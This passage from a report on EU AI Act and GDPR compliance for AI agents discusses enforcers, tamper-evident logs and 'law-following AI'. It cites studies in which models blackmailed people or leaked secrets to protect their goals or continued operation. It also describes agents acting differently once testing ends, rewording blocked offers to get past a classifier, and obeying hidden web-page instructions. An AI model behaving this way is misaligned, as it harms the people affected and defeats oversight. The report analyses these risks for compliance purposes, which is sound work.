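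| Duty | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Support the AI literacy of staff (Article 4) | Applies to all deployers |
| Avoid prohibited practices (Article 5) | Applies; two prohibitions on sexual imagery started on 2 December |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | Applies since 2 August, to the system's provider |
| Assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months (Article 26) | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
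| Assess the effect of certain high-risk systems on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |

Article 26 applies from the earlier date to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from the later date to AI in regulated products such as machinery.

An agent that sells concert tickets is probably not high-risk, so Article 26 would not bind the ticket seller even in 2028. It would apply if the company also used the agent to screen job applicants. The duty to tell Alice that she is talking to a machine falls on the "provider", but a company that commissions an agent and runs it under its own name may be both provider and deployer.

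The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) softens the literacy duty. Companies must support their employees' AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The text does not affect the GDPR, so the ticket seller gets no extra time to comply with the GDPR's rules on accountability, data protection by design or automated decisions.

### The enforcer's log as evidence

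The authority can use the log to answer some of its questions precisely. The log can show that Alice withdrew her consent at 14:00 on 5 March, that the agent emailed her a week later, and which version of the consent formula allowed the email. It can also show how long the company took to erase her telephone number and which employee approved an exception.

If a court later rejects the company's reading of "similar products", the company can run a monitor with the corrected formula over the old log and find the customers it wronged. This works only if the log is detailed enough. An event logged as `send_email(Alice, service)` contains the company's own label for the message, which the authority can't check without the text, so the company should also keep the text for a limited time.

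The log can't show much of what matters legally, including whether Alice gave her consent freely, whether any email bypassed the instrumentation, and whether the lawyer who approved a purpose weighed the interests correctly.

The log also comes from the party under investigation, which could have altered it. One common protection is to chain the entries together. If e₁, e₂, … are the entries and H is a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, the software calculates:

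```
h₁ = H(e₁)
hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ followed by eᵢ)
```

Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If the company deposits the latest fingerprint with an outsider each day, it can't rewrite old entries unnoticed. But the chain is no evidence that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

The log can also count against the company. Suppose it records 400 blocked attempts to send unlawful marketing, month after month. The blocks show that the enforcer worked, but also that the company knew about a persistent fault. Some of the agent's other attempts may have got through. Under Article 83 of the GDPR, an authority setting a fine considers both negligence and the company's technical measures, so the log may support either side.

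The amended AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office order companies whose AI systems it supervises to explain those systems and to retain data and documents. A company that gives the Office incorrect or misleading information risks a fine, which is another reason not to overstate what a "clean" log proves.

A log about Alice is itself personal data. To prove that it erased her address, the company has to keep some record of her request. It can intrude less on her privacy by logging a customer code instead of her name, and by storing personal details outside the chain so that it can delete them without breaking the fingerprints. It also needs to set a date for erasing the log.

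### Agents that obey the law themselves

All these duties fall on people and organisations. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law also impose duties directly on AI agents, and require them to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for order those actions. It is mainly about agents that can do any computer task as well as a human expert. A government that relied on "AI henchmen", agents that carry out unlawful orders, could abuse its power more easily than one whose officials might refuse. Lawsuits afterwards are a weak safeguard, because immunity rules often protect officials and the state.

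O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this approach does not need formulas because models can already read statutes with some reliability. They expect future agents to find the applicable law, track changes to it and consult lawyers in hard cases. Earlier legal scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code before a system went into use. O'Keefe and colleagues present their proposal as a complement to holding companies liable.

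More than forty scholars discussed the idea in Cambridge in August 2025. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises the case for using law instead of moral values as the standard for agents. Democratic institutions make the law, its sources are written down, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. The proceedings also record several objections:

- Giving duties to agents may distract attention from the companies that develop them. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that developers and users should themselves have to ensure that their agents follow the law.
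- An agent with duties but no rights may be impossible to judge fairly, since a fair hearing usually includes a defence and an appeal.
- Some participants thought that ordinary liability could control private companies well enough. Others doubted this because companies insure themselves, and insurance against cyberattacks seems not to have improved security much.

The proposal's proponents consider it strongest for government and are unsure when such requirements would be justified elsewhere. Even if one were justified for the ticket seller, it would add to the company's duties, not replace them. If a law-following agent sent Alice an unlawful email, the company would still be the controller.

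Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts the legal part of the proposal but doubts the technical part. Spanish law already has entities that can own separate assets and pay fines without being legal persons, and an agent could have a similar status, with a reserved fund to pay its penalties. The harder problem is "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during testing but behaves differently afterwards. Hernandez Delgado cites simulations in which all 16 models tested sometimes blackmailed people, leaked secrets or did other harm when their goals or continued operation were at stake. Explicit prohibitions reduced this behaviour but did not end it.

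The results come from 2024 and 2025 models in artificial situations, so we can infer little from them about how often a current agent would break the law while selling tickets. But they show that passing a test before release is weak evidence of later conduct. Hernandez Delgado therefore wants repeated tests, including tests of whether the agent refuses lawful requests, as well as outside monitoring and the power to restrict an agent already in use. An enforcer could provide part of that control.

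A further criticism concerns interpretation. An agent that follows the letter of the law may look for the nearest action the wording does not forbid. One that follows its spirit has to judge what the law is for, and Hernandez Delgado argues that this brings back the disputes about values that the proposal was meant to avoid. This objection probably goes too far, because judges consider the purposes of statutes every day without first agreeing on a moral theory. But the first problem fully applies to formulas, since an agent can satisfy the letter of the consent rule by rewording a blocked offer until the classifier accepts it.

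### What an enforcer and a trained agent each miss

The ticket seller could use an enforcer, an agent trained to refuse unlawful acts, or both. They fail in different situations:

| Situation | Enforcer | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Alice withdrew her consent on the website an hour ago | Blocks the newsletter | Sends it, unless it has the current consent record |
| A service message contains an advertisement | Lets it through if the classifier mislabels it | May recognise the advertisement and remove it |
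| An erasure deadline expires overnight | Erases the data | Does nothing if no conversation is running |
| A manager orders the agent to invent customer reviews | Lets it through, because no formula covers reviews | May refuse |
| A web page contains hidden instructions to send Bob's data to a stranger | Blocks the call if a formula covers it | May follow the instructions |
| Alice withdraws consent, then asks for next season's programme | Blocks the reply | May recognise that she asked for it |

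The enforcer does better where the answer depends on records and deadlines, and the agent does better where it depends on meaning or on a law that nobody has formalised. A proof about the enforcer can cover every possible trace, provided the events are correct, whereas the evidence for the agent comes only from tests. Hernandez Delgado, for example, cites results from eight models that received 322 requests for help with breaches of the laws of war. Most models refused more than 90% of them, but those requests were openly unlawful, while an offer in a refund notice is easy to overlook.

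Agents may apply standards such as reasonableness better than formulas do. Lawfare describes a study in which language models judged negligence much as human jurors do, giving more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness. Many scholars think cost and effectiveness should count for more, so it is unclear whether an agent should copy jurors. A trained agent might also learn to refuse certain groups of customers more often, for example by treating men as more likely to be violent. A formula treats identical events the same way, unless their labels are biased.

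Using both reduces the errors, but by how much depends on how often both make the same mistakes. In the earlier invented example, the classifier let through 20 of 400 unlawful emails. If the agent declined to write 90% of such emails and its mistakes were independent of the classifier's, only two would reach customers. But both may mistake some offers for service messages, so the real number would probably be between two and 20.

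### The freedom to contest a reading or break a rule

Some legal scholars object to using code to prevent violations, even when the code works, because people lose the chance to argue about the rule before it takes effect.

Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, examine this problem in public administration. Their example is the EU limit on lorry drivers' hours, which have to be calculated by the tachograph, a device in the cab. Writing such a law in a formal language removes ambiguities for the programmer, but most drivers could not read it, and they may receive a decision without reasons. Authorities have to give reasons so that the person affected can understand the decision and contest it. Computing even "driving time", which looks clear and has a legal definition, causes problems, and the rules on drivers'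 hours have led to court cases in Spain, France and Germany. Guintchev and colleagues list advantages and drawbacks of formal and natural language without choosing one.

COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law led by legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, examined a related concern, that code automatically applies a single interpretation.

For the ticket seller, the objection matters most when the company relies on its reading to refuse Alice something, such as the erasure of her seat preferences. The GDPR then requires the company to tell her why it refused, and "the formula returned false" would not be an adequate reason. The company must also tell her that she can complain to an authority or go to court.

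Bart Custers, whose work Lawfare cites, argues that perfect enforcement through technology impedes the development of legal systems, which would be a reason to leave some room to break rules. For example, in the dispute over the Romanian news journal's newsletter, an enforcer with the national authority's reading of the law built in would have blocked the emails, and the CJEU would have had no case in which to widen the exception for existing customers.

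Breaking a rule can also be right in an emergency. Suppose Alice has restricted the use of her telephone number while the company checks whether it is correct, and a fire breaks out near the hall on the night of her concert. The GDPR allows restricted data to be used to protect the rights of *another* person but does not expressly mention her own safety. A sensible employee would text her anyway, but an enforcer with the plain restriction rule would block the message.

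### Overrides, appeals and published readings

The company can allow for the fire by letting a named employee override the restriction for one hour, with a recorded reason:

```
ALWAYS FORALL item, person, purpose.
  use(item, person, purpose)
    AND ((NOT lift(item, person)) SINCE restrict(item, person))
  IMPLIES EXISTS employee, reason.
    ONCE[0,1h] override(employee, purpose, reason)
```

The enforcer can still guarantee this rule by suppressing the use of data. It now guarantees that nobody uses restricted data unless an employee has taken responsibility for it within the past hour. As with a lawyer's approval, the agent must not be able to create the override event, and a second person should review each override the next day. Some rules don't need an override, such as a rule about newsletters, since an emergency is unlikely to require sending one.

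An override also lets the company test an arguable reading openly. Its lawyer could authorise one campaign for opera weekends, record why they are "similar" to concerts, and defend that view if the authority objects. The company would risk a fine, as the Romanian journal did, but it would do so deliberately.

Customers need a way to challenge decisions too. If Alice contests a ban on buying tickets, the enforcer can stop the company from applying it until a person has reviewed her case:

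```
ALWAYS FORALL person, ban.
  apply(ban, person) IMPLIES
    NOT ((NOT reviewed(ban)) SINCE contested(person, ban))
```

Suspending a ban during a review goes further than the GDPR, which does not generally require it. It also gives real touts extra time, especially if they can contest the same ban repeatedly. A short deadline for the reviewer and a limit of one appeal per ban would limit that time. The reviewer must have the authority to lift the ban and, if the formula is wrong, to have it changed for other customers.

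People cannot make use of an appeal if they do not know that a rule affected them. The company could therefore publish its readings in ordinary language: which products it treats as similar, how long it keeps each kind of data, and which requests it refuses. Customers, consumer groups and authorities could then object to a reading before it affects thousands of people. The company should publish enough for Alice to recognise which rule it applied to her and explain why she thinks the rule is wrong. It need not publish how its classifier detects touts or hidden advertising, because that would help people evade detection.
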